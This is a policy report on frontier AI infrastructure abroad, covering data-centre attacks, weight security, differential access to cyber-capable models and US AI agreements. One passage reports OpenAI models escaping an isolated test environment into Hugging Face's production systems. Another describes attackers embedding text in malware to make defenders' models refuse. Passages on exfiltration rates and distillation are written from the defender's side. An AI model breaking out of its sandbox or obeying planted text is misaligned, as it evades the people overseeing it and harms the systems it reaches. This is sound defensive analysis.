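Where the table lists only expert assessment, incidents may still have happened without becoming public. A lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe, because most AI companies don't have to report breaches. IAPS notes that OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker had no connection to a foreign government.

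### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Physical attack is the threat best documented publicly. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks. AWS reported structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, 2026), and said that water from its fire-suppression systems had caused further damage.

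AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres meant to fail independently. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that two of the three zones in the UAE went offline. It cites the Uptime Institute, which called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. Around 60 AWS services stopped working properly, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*.

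Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again in late March, according to CRN's *AWS Data Center ‘Disrupted’ By Drones In Middle East*. Tom's Hardware dates the last reported strike to early April, and the whole Bahrain region went offline that month. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* reports that Amazon said on April 30 that repairs in both countries would take several months.

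On September 15, AWS gave up on recovering some customer data from the facilities hit by Iranian strikes. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that customers have permanently lost anything they stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. Most customers had already moved, using backups where they had them. AWS is still replacing equipment in the UAE and does not plan another update on Bahrain until early 2027.

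Having several zones protects an AWS region's customers from a fire or a power failure at one building. It did not protect the Bahrain region because the zones were close enough together for Iran to reach them all. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that all the zones in an AWS region lie within 100 kilometres of one another. AWS's guards, fences and cameras were meant to stop intruders and were no use against drones.

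A strike like this would threaten a frontier developer's service more than its secrets. The developer would lose the chips but still have its weights elsewhere. It could send customers' requests to another region only if it had spare capacity there, which it might not have had during the shortage of early 2026.

Customers' data is harder to replace, and rules meant to protect it can increase the risk of losing it. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) notes that Saudi and Emirati data rules favoured hosting inside the country, especially for government and regulated industries. Such rules limit foreign control over the data but can also leave every copy within range of the same missiles. A government that hosts frontier AI in a dangerous region would be wise to allow encrypted backups in a friendly country.

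### How the UAE is responding

The UAE is revising the plans for its largest AI project, a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the government will probably spread the later phases across the country instead of building everything on one 26-square-kilometre site. Officials are also considering drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls. The most sensitive data, such as military data, might be stored inside mountains.

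Reuters relied on unnamed sources and could not establish how close the new plan was to approval, but the officials' motive is clear. In an April video, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase, as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near an air base that hosts US troops.

Construction never stopped, according to an executive at a state-owned AI company quoted in El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, and by October the first 200 megawatts were almost finished. It is less clear who will use the remaining capacity. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of the campus, had still not signed a lease in September. OpenAI had already gone nine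 months without signing when the war began, so the war can't fully explain this.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that physical defences are expensive and may not stop sustained attacks by cheap drones or protect the power supply outside the site. Spreading out the buildings reduces the damage from a single strike but gives the operator more places to guard against thieves.

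Dispersal is also a bigger problem for training models than for serving customers. Under Thiergart and colleagues' rules, the machines that handle the weights would have to be in one facility, and staff would have to carry large amounts of data between facilities on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Serving customers is easier to divide because each site can use its own copy of the model. A dispersed Emirati campus would therefore be better suited to serving customers than to training frontier models.

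### The five security levels

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a developer at that level could probably stop. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, summarises some of them. A developer can stop amateurs at level one, professionals looking for easy targets at level two, and criminal syndicates and insiders at level three. At level four, it can stop the ordinary operations of the most capable state hackers.

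Level five, usually called SL5, covers those states' top-priority operations. Thiergart and colleagues imagine the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working on an attack for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

According to an essay published by the think tank IFP, no data centre met that standard in 2025, and none could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a determined attack by a leading state. The developers' commitments also fell far short of the standard. Google DeepMind planned only level two for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures for comparable models. Both companies may have raised their standards since.

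Anthropic has publicly acknowledged that its security needed work. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company announced on November 30, 2026, that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives better protection of the model's weights and better alignment as the two main reasons. Anthropic said no incident had prompted the delay.

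If American sites do not meet SL5, a developer can't reasonably require a site in another country, such as Denmark, to meet it before placing an ordinary commercial model there. A fairer test is whether the model would be as hard to steal from the Danish site as from the American site where it already runs.

### Time and money

Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that has consulted security staff from several frontier developers. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to. The first draft of its standard, from March 2026, concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare.

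RAND is more optimistic about sites that only run finished models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies could build such sites to SL5 now, with proven technology. The two timetables are compatible because the Task Force's standard also covers training and research, which involve more people, constantly changing software and much more data. RAND's design avoids much of this by fixing the software in advance, keeping almost everyone out and limiting outside connections.

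Published cost estimates are much less precise than the timetables. IFP estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposes that the US government own them. But the largest ordinary sites also cost tens of billions, so this estimate gives little idea of how much the security adds. IFP recommends building small, inference-only pilot sites first, which would give a better estimate. It does not give a price for each of the lower levels.

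Someone other than the developer may have to pay for better security. IAPS and IFP both argue that companies spend too little on it, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. A company that spends heavily when its competitors don't also puts itself at a disadvantage. A host government could cover the shortfall, and this might be a better use of public money than subsidising electricity, which data-centre owners barely need it to do. But no developer is known to have agreed to host a frontier model somewhere because the government had paid for better security.

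### Protecting a model in someone else's building

A developer that rents data-centre space abroad has to worry that the operator's staff could access its model weights. Encrypted computation, also called confidential computing, is meant to let the developer use the operator's machines without trusting the staff. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only inside its own protected memory and encrypts anything it sends out. Before releasing the decryption key, the developer can require cryptographic proof that the chip is genuine and is running approved software. If this works as intended, even someone who controls the rest of the server never sees usable weights.

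Current chips do not fully achieve this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for some of their protection, and that manufacturers do not promise protection against physical attacks. This gap is serious for a foreign site, because a host government that seized a data centre would have physical access to the chips. Chip designers take years to develop new security features, so AI developers would have to ask for them well in advance.

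A second safeguard is to limit how fast data can leave the building. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, and the site serves 10,000 users at once with 50 tokens a second each. At about four bytes per token, the answers need only two megabytes a second. If the connection can carry no more than that, a thief using all of it would need more than 11 days to send out the weights, and customers would notice immediately that their answers had stopped.

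The same safeguard is weaker at a larger site. A site with 100,000 users would need a connection ten times as fast, and the thief would then need only about 28 hours. A developer could give each group of machines its own limit, but it would then have more connections to watch. Restricting the flow is therefore most useful for giving guards and monitoring systems time to respond.

Staff vetting is harder to transfer across borders. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of checks, from basic screening to interviews with employees and people who know them. Only people with the highest clearance could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they could not work there alone. But Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough to stop a leading intelligence service. At a foreign site, the developer and the two governments would also have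 to agree on who does the vetting and whose citizens may work there.

The strictest protections also conflict with wide access. Thiergart and colleagues designed their SL5 network for training and internal use, so it has no internet connection. RAND recommends its inference sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says their restrictions make them unsuitable for general use. A ministry could send staff to a secure room to use a model protected this way, but the insurer in Copenhagen could not connect its claims software to it. Countries that want ordinary businesses to have access need a good middle level of security more than they need SL5.

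### Standards that do not yet exist

A host country has no accepted way to prove that a data centre is secure enough for a frontier model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared the most widely used security standards and found that none was designed for sites that train AI models. For example, they do not adequately protect checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training to recover from failures. A thief could carry away any of these copies. Developers and data-centre operators therefore have to treat these sites like any other data centre or invent their own rules.

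The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a first draft in July 2026. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covers only the computing environment, meaning the machines, networks, storage and software. It leaves the building, power and cooling, supply chain and staff to a related project.

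NIST's draft is an analysis with basic recommendations, so a data centre can't yet pass or fail it. Following it is voluntary, but the law firm Wiley expects it to influence government contracts and commercial practice, as earlier NIST publications have (*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, 2026).

IAPS argues that a finished standard would let governments set clear conditions for exports and let companies show investors, insurers and customers how secure their sites are. A country that met the conditions would then have a stronger case for hosting data centres. But a standard written only in Washington could become one more requirement that allies can't influence, so they have good reason to take part while it is still a draft.

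### Which models could run where

In August 2026, Brookings argued that the useful question is which "assets and workloads" may go to which jurisdictions, and on what conditions, rather than whether frontier AI infrastructure should ever be abroad. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, helps fund the project, and Google has a commercial interest in the answer.

Brookings wants to assess each host country's laws, security and alignment with American interests, as well as who would own and operate the site. Even close allies may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. If many American companies came to depend on sites in one country, its government could use that dependence as leverage in a dispute. Brookings presents both as risks to study and cites no case of a host seizing or exploiting a frontier AI site.

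Brookings plans to publish its framework over the following nine months. In the meantime, the evidence on security suggests a rough order of priority that starts with the most sensitive work.

| Workload | What the site would hold | Reasonable conditions for a foreign site |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model, or using one for AI research | Unreleased weights and research methods | A very close ally and the strongest available security |
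| Serving the newest model to customers | Current weights and customers' data | Encrypted computation, hardware checks, vetted staff, limits on outgoing data and backups abroad |
| Serving an older model | Less valuable weights and customers' data | Good commercial security, hardware checks and backups abroad |
| Running an open-weight model | Customers' data, but no secret weights | Ordinary data protection and backups abroad |

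Stolen model weights lose value quickly. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by well under a year in cybersecurity, so a thief who stole a year-old model would probably gain little that they could not already download for free. Developers could therefore place older models in many more countries at modest risk, though this would not help customers that need the newest ones.

Iranian state media claimed that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work, so a site that runs an old model for an army may be in more danger of physical attack than one that runs a new model for insurers. A contract with the host government cannot remove that danger.

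War on the Rocks proposes much stricter conditions for the Gulf. Every site would keep a log of who used the model weights, and American auditors could inspect it. The chips would report their location and what kind of work they were doing. If a banned supplier or employee became involved, the site's computing quota would automatically fall under the terms of the contract until the operator fixed the problem.

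### Fears that better security does not answer

Data-centre security protects against theft, sabotage and physical attack, but none of these was the reported reason for the 2026 restrictions. Anthropic feared that customers would misuse Mythos through ordinary requests. It understood the June order to be about a jailbreak, though CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the government's stated concerns as undefined. Even a highly secure data centre in Europe would not have kept Fable 5 available to European customers on the evening of the order.

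Guarding the weights does not stop distillation, because the copier needs only the model's answers. Guo and Tomlinson want data centres to help detect large automated attempts, but this means watching customers more closely, which could make access harder.

The evidence that security can widen access is slightly better for customers' security than for that of data centres. Anthropic's security requirements for new Glasswing members may have helped overcome the White House's objections to expanding the list. A bank or ministry that wants a restricted model would probably gain more by securing its own systems than by waiting for a protected data centre nearby.

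Some protections could even make access more political. A developer that can check a chip remotely before releasing an encryption key can also refuse to release it, and the US government could order it to refuse. War on the Rocks counts this as an advantage because it would give Washington "real veto power" when a partner breaks the security rules. The host would have a safer data centre but no more say over whether the models in it keep running.

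## Release rules that could make restriction narrower

However secure the data centres are, some customers will get some models late as long as developers and officials have good reason to fear misuse by customers. Several proposals would leave some delay in place but are meant to shorten it, apply it to fewer people and let everyone know the rules in advance.

### A head start for defenders

Almost a year before Anthropic restricted Mythos, the IAPS report *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) proposed "differential access", which means controlling who can use AI's hacking abilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. Developers would promote low-risk abilities as widely as possible, distribute medium-risk abilities in a controlled way, giving certain defenders priority, and restrict high-risk abilities most tightly. Because the limits depend on the ability,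 a developer could let everyone use a model to check code and still restrict its help with writing attacks.

In a staged release, the developer first gives the model to organisations that maintain widely used software. They look for flaws and release fixes, so anyone who installs the fixes is safer by the time attackers have a comparable model. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the company delayed its Astra model because of the hacking abilities it showed in safety tests. Days later, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

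Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare such restrictions to a pandemic lockdown, which buys time but doesn't cure the disease. That time is short, since they put open-weight models about eight months behind the frontier. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments suggest that China either already has similar hacking abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. A restriction lasting much longer than that would mainly hold back law-abiding customers, which is a good reason to give every restriction an end date.

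### How OpenAI vets its customers

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 to let security professionals use its models for work that the public versions often refuse. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports a plan to expand it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that Trusted Access has since become the vetting system for Daybreak, OpenAI's wider cybersecurity programme.

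An organisation applies through OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form. It has to identify itself, explain its professional use of the models and agree to answer further questions before and after it gets access. OpenAI also monitors what members do, limits them to approved uses and requires legal attestations. Since September 1, individual members have needed a hardware security key to protect their accounts. OpenAI admits that these checks will not stop all misuse.

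OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains what members get in return. For public users, a separate system screens requests, and the model is trained to refuse some of those that get through. The first tier, Daybreak Blue, removes the screening. The second, Daybreak Red, offers a model that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. The table shows the share of advanced requests, such as to bypass a login or chain several flaws into one attack, that each version completed in OpenAI's own test.

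| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Public | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red, earlier model | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red, August model | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

This test covers only the riskiest kind of work, where Blue looks almost useless. OpenAI still recommends Blue to most defenders for reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. The Red model did worse than the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws and writing good reports about them, so a defender without access to Red may lose less than the table suggests.

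Refusals can harm defenders during an attack. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post by WWT, a company that advises on security, says some attackers now put text in their malware to make a defender's model refuse to analyse it. The attackers can use open-weight models that nobody monitors.

Vetting the customer does not make the model safe to run. In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped what the company believed was an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the models did what their instructions required, and that people failed by turning down the safeguards and isolating the test badly. An identity check would not have helped, because the user was OpenAI itself. OpenAI now advises Daybreak members to keep the models away from sensitive systems and the open internet.

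### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The case for early access depends on defenders fixing the flaws they find, since attackers can still exploit any that remain. The Firefox fixes are a good example of such repairs, and there are now a few examples from outside the United States.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, users of the company's cyber models or tools include NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry. ENISA found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have fixes. One, in a program for tracking vulnerabilities, could have let an attacker take over someone's account by reusing an old account-recovery link, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses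 vulnérabilités*.

The Polish case is stronger. Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router operating system, and tested the flaws on real equipment. MikroTik released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had observed.

OpenAI researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Google issued a fix. This is evidence for letting a developer search for flaws before release, but weaker evidence for giving customers access. OpenAI also reported more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system. In August it was still working with others to disclose and repair them.

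These repairs show that early access can help, but not how much. OpenAI chose which successes to publish, and nobody has compared the results with what the same teams could have done using a public model. The number of reports is a poor measure of progress, because someone has to check each candidate flaw before fixing it. eWeek's *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning* notes that Mythos produced 23,019 of them. False alarms may be a smaller problem than slow repair, at least when experts direct the search. In a November review that OpenAI cites, ENISA and the EU's emergency response team examined 27 software projects, whose maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 reports they assessed.

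### Public criteria, a deadline and an appeal

Even after OpenAI approves a customer, a government can overrule that decision. Woodward and Rogoyski want the governments of producer states to publish their criteria and procedures for restricting a model. They argue that restricting one through an unexplained letter maximises uncertainty and pushes customers towards rival suppliers.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives the most detailed version of such rules. Under its proposal, a developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will review it. The review should have a maximum length, and if officials miss the deadline, the developer can release the model unless they name the law that lets them hold it longer.

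Every review would end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named law. The developer would get written reasons, with only narrow redactions for national security, and could appeal to a different authority. De Mooy also wants published criteria for the list of approved organisations. Each year, the government would report how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

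The most important change in De Mooy's rules is that a restriction would end if officials did nothing. At present, an official who does nothing keeps a cautious developer waiting, as OpenAI waited in July. The new default would make officials spend their time on the models that worry them most, but an understaffed agency might let a hazardous model through because it had run out of time.

Rules that a developer could enforce, including a right of appeal, would probably have to come from Congress. In August, a group of senators asked for a public framework set in law (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). A law limiting the government's power over releases would have a drawback for developers, because it would also confirm that the power exists.

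### Exempting allied defenders

Woodward and Rogoyski's other main proposal is that producer states keep some allied users connected even during a general ban. They name national cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and the teams that respond to attacks. They advise dependent states to seek advance consultation and remedies as well.

The Commerce Department's June list of exempted American organisations could be a template for narrower restrictions. Anthropic already knew which organisations had joined Glasswing, so a standing list that included allied hospitals and cyber agencies could have preserved their access from the first evening. Consulting allies would help even if it gave them only a day's notice, because a hospital could use that day to switch to another model.

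Access has widened since June, when Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) described most of the world as excluded. Clubic reports that ENISA got access to OpenAI's models in July after months of effort. By September 10 the European Commission had confirmed that ENISA was also testing Mythos 5, though not the newest version. So at least one allied agency has obtained the kind of model that the June order took away. The foreign public bodies that OpenAI names are all in Europe or part of NATO, which gives a ministry in Kenya or Indonesia little reason to expect access.

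The EU is also trying to make its own applicants easier to approve. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that developers often don't explain who gets access or how. It promises a "Blueprint" by the end of 2026 with suggested access criteria for public authorities, infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers. The Blueprint should also include a plan for what to do if a company or foreign government withdraws a model. But it will only be guidance, so developers and the US government can ignore it.

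### A hospital network applies

Suppose a network of hospitals in Portugal wants to use a restricted model to search for flaws in software that the network wrote to connect patient records with laboratory equipment. Nobody else will fix this software. The model's developer is willing to provide access, but US officials have to approve its customers. The second column of the table describes a system like the one CNBC's sources reported in July. The third describes a hypothetical system that applies De Mooy's deadline to customers as well as models.

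| Stage | Unpublished list | Published rules with an allied exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | The network applies without knowing the criteria | Hospitals in allied countries qualify if they meet listed security conditions |
| Preparation | It has to guess which weaknesses matter | It buys security keys, names the staff who will use the model and builds an isolated test system |
| Decision | Officials can take as long as they like | Officials have 30 days to object |
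| Refusal | It may never learn that a foreign supplier was the problem | It gets written reasons, replaces the supplier or appeals |
| New export ban | It loses access with other foreigners | It keeps access unless officials identify a specific risk |

The difference in time could decide whether access is worth having. Suppose attackers will have a comparable open-weight model in eight months, approval through the unpublished list takes four months, and the network then needs three months to install its fixes. Ignoring the time spent searching for flaws, the network would be ready only one month before attackers had the model. If approval took one month, the lead would be four months. Cutting installation from three months to one would help nearly as much, giving the network a three-month lead even with the slow approval.

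Organisations are often slow to install security fixes. In an ENISA survey reported in Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026), 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to install critical fixes on critical systems. A hospital needs staff who can supervise the model and test each fix without interrupting care, and Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that many hospitals have them. They suggest sending in engineers, or giving the model to security companies that already protect many customers. The second option would probably be more useful to most hospitals than an account of their own, and officials would have fewer applications to check.

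### Reducing the need for restriction

The case for restricting a model is weaker when the model could do less damage. R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* argues that finding and fixing flaws works better than limiting who can use the best tools. Ee and Kraprayoon think both are necessary, but would put much more effort into repair. They want a government programme on the scale of the one that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. It would choose which defenders to help first, turn models into tools those defenders can use, and help install them. As a small precedent, a US health research programme is spending more than $40 million to find and fix flaws automatically for hospitals.

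OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help for essential services in the United States and abroad. That is far more money, but the subsidised access will last only six months, and subsidising its own products also helps OpenAI find customers. More fixes will also cause problems. ENISA (2026) expects frequent updates to interrupt services more often and worries that volunteers who maintain free software will get too many reports. Better defence can shorten each restriction, but the next model may find flaws that this one missed.

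Biology is harder because a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software fix, which a company can send around the world in a day. The European Commission names biology as another area where misuse of general-purpose models could endanger public health. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting outbreaks sooner would reduce the danger but not remove it. In the meantime, developers can keep the restriction narrow by blocking dangerous biology requests in the public version and giving vetted researchers fewer limits. A hospital's security team would then have no reason to wait for a biological review.

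Distillation also gives developers a commercial reason to restrict access, and Ee and Kraprayoon call distillation "profoundly difficult to stop". A developer can limit how much each account uses, hide the model's reasoning and look for accounts that send suspiciously similar questions. Usage limits alone are weak, because a copier who needs ten billion tokens can collect them in ten days with 100 accounts that each produce ten million a day. Identity checks make it harder to open 100 accounts, so the two measures work better together.

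Heavy use doesn't prove that a customer is copying the model. NATO, for example, has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month for its security work. Developers therefore have to look at what customers ask, which is awkward for a hospital whose requests might contain patient data. But closing accounts that seem to be copying the model would harm fewer people than refusing service to everyone in a country.

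### The case for secrecy

Officials have good reasons to keep some of the rules secret. Publishing a precise threshold could show an adversary which abilities American officials fear and how well they can measure them, and a developer might train a model to score just below it. Officials also need to be able to act quickly, because they sometimes learn of a danger after a model is in use, when a long procedure would leave the public exposed.

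De Mooy accepts that the tests should stay classified but would publish what triggers them. US export rules have worked this way for decades. They specified the encryption key length and the computer performance at which a licence was needed, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, the simplest public trigger is the amount of computation used in training. Earlier US proposals set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act set it at 10²⁵. De Mooy would use such a threshold only to select models for closer testing, because better algorithms and later training can make a model more dangerous without exceeding it.

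The need for speed justifies an emergency power, but not an open-ended one. An order could take effect at once and lapse after two weeks unless officials gave written reasons. When Fable 5 was offline for 18 days in June, that rule would have forced the government to give written reasons or let the model return sooner.

### Whether vetting favours large firms

Secret rules are worst for companies without government contacts. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had shown the framework to a selected group of technology companies and left out most smaller and open-source developers. A large developer can therefore prepare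 for a review that its smaller competitors know little about.

Published rules would remove that advantage, but applicants would still have to do the work of meeting them. A bank can assign lawyers and a security team to an application, while a three-person company that maintains a widely used program may have neither. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI says it does not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and prefers automatic checks that don't depend on a manager's judgement. OpenAI accepts individuals as well as organisations, and SecurityBrief US reports that its free scanning service has reached more than 1,000 open-source projects. A small team can benefit from such a scan without passing a full security review.

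Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that the companies' programmes are too limited and that the federal government should lead an expansion. Public money could bring in water utilities and small hospitals that no developer would find profitable to serve. But an office that chooses which defenders to help can also leave out those it dislikes, so the case for a federal programme is much stronger if the programme publishes its criteria and allows appeals.

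## Agreements between governments: what they promise about access

Published release rules would make restrictions more predictable, but the US government could still rewrite them. An allied government that wants a firmer assurance could seek a promise from the US government. In 2025 and 2026 the United States signed a series of documents about AI with other governments, and officials often described them as giving partners access to American technology.

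An agreement between governments would have helped a European customer on the evening of June 12 only if it covered the use of models as well as chips and data centres, bound the US government, and gave the customer some remedy if that government broke the agreement. No agreement published so far does all three.

### Three tiers of countries

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 was a US regulation, but it set how many more advanced chips many countries could import if they signed an agreement with the United States. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that the rule put countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could buy none. Each country in the large middle group could import the equivalent of 50,000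 H100 chips between 2025 and 2027, or 100,000 with a signed agreement. Even the higher limit is less than half the number of chips at Colossus 1.

Cloud companies that met strict security standards could exceed these caps, but American ones had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States. They could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power in the middle group and no more than 7% in any one of its countries.

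The rule also controlled the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", the Bureau of Industry and Security's term for closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers could not store these weights in arms-embargoed countries and could export them only to companies headquartered in close allies, under strict security conditions.

Carnegie criticised the rule's choice of close allies, which left Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland in the middle group with no described way to move up. It still recommended keeping some form of tiers, because the alternative, bargaining with each country separately, would require dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, more than the State and Commerce Departments could handle. Officials might give valuable technology away for minor trade concessions, or block exports simply because they couldn't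 process the applications.

The Trump administration decided to bargain anyway. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The formal repeal came 18 months later, in the November 2026 chip rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that until then it was unclear which parts of the old rule still applied. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the repeal also removed the control on model weights, so developers now face one less legal obstacle to running closed models in allied countries.

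### What the UAE received

The UAE got the most detailed of the separate agreements. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership, and its first project was the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) describes the partnership as a set of investments in both countries.

The UAE's current right to buy chips comes from a US regulation that took effect on July 10, 2026. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets UAE government agencies import advanced chips without a licence, but that approval doesn't cover state-owned companies or government contractors. Two Emirati AI companies can also import freely until April 6, 2027. If they have not become US companies by then, they will have to apply to stay on the list.

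Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* identifies the two companies as G42 and Core42, and lists the eight approved American companies as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not on the list, so it would need its own approval or a licence to bring chips into the UAE.

Chip exports to the UAE still require a licence unless BIS has approved the buyer by name, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*. Some press reports wrongly described the change as the end of chip licences for the UAE. Even so, Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* reports that the UAE has a status that neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia has.

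Few other middle powers could match what the UAE offered in return for US AI chips. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that Emirati forces carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. The UAE had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

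According to the same report, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national-security adviser who controls G42, joined a deal in January 2025 to pay $500 million for 49% of a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had started. Democrats call this a conflict of interest, which the White House denies.

In return, the UAE got permission to buy chips, which the United States can withdraw. BIS adopted the July rule without advance notice or public comment, as export law allows, and it could narrow the rule in the same way. The rule doesn't oblige any company to sell chips to the UAE or give anyone there a right to use a particular model. Emirati officials have indicated that American investors will take over G42. That would make G42's access safer, but the UAE would have less control over its main AI company.

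### Saudi Arabia's memorandum

Saudi Arabia has a much vaguer arrangement. In November 2025, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced a memorandum that gives the kingdom "access to world-leading American systems" while protecting US technology. Kelley's *U.S. and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* reports that the White House, when asked, said it had no further details.

Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, the US Issue Joint Statement* gives the two governments' account of their AI partnership. The partnership covers the supply of advanced chips, AI infrastructure, applications and investment, and relies on the kingdom's land, energy and location. The statement contains no quantities, dates or conditions for stopping supply, and does not mention the newest models. Its term "systems" might mean anything from servers to a chatbot subscription.

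The only firm number comes from the House Republican Policy Committee, which says the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 70,000 advanced chips to two companies based in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The approval limits how many chips the companies may buy but does not commit anyone to deliver them.

### American AI as a package

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created in July 2025 through Executive Order 14320, comes closer to covering models. Companies form a consortium that offers foreign buyers a package of chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications. US officials then promote the package abroad.

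Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), American content should normally make up at least 51% of the hardware's value, and Americans should normally own at least 51% of the company behind the model. No supplier of the parts of the export package that handle data, security or applications may be under Chinese control.

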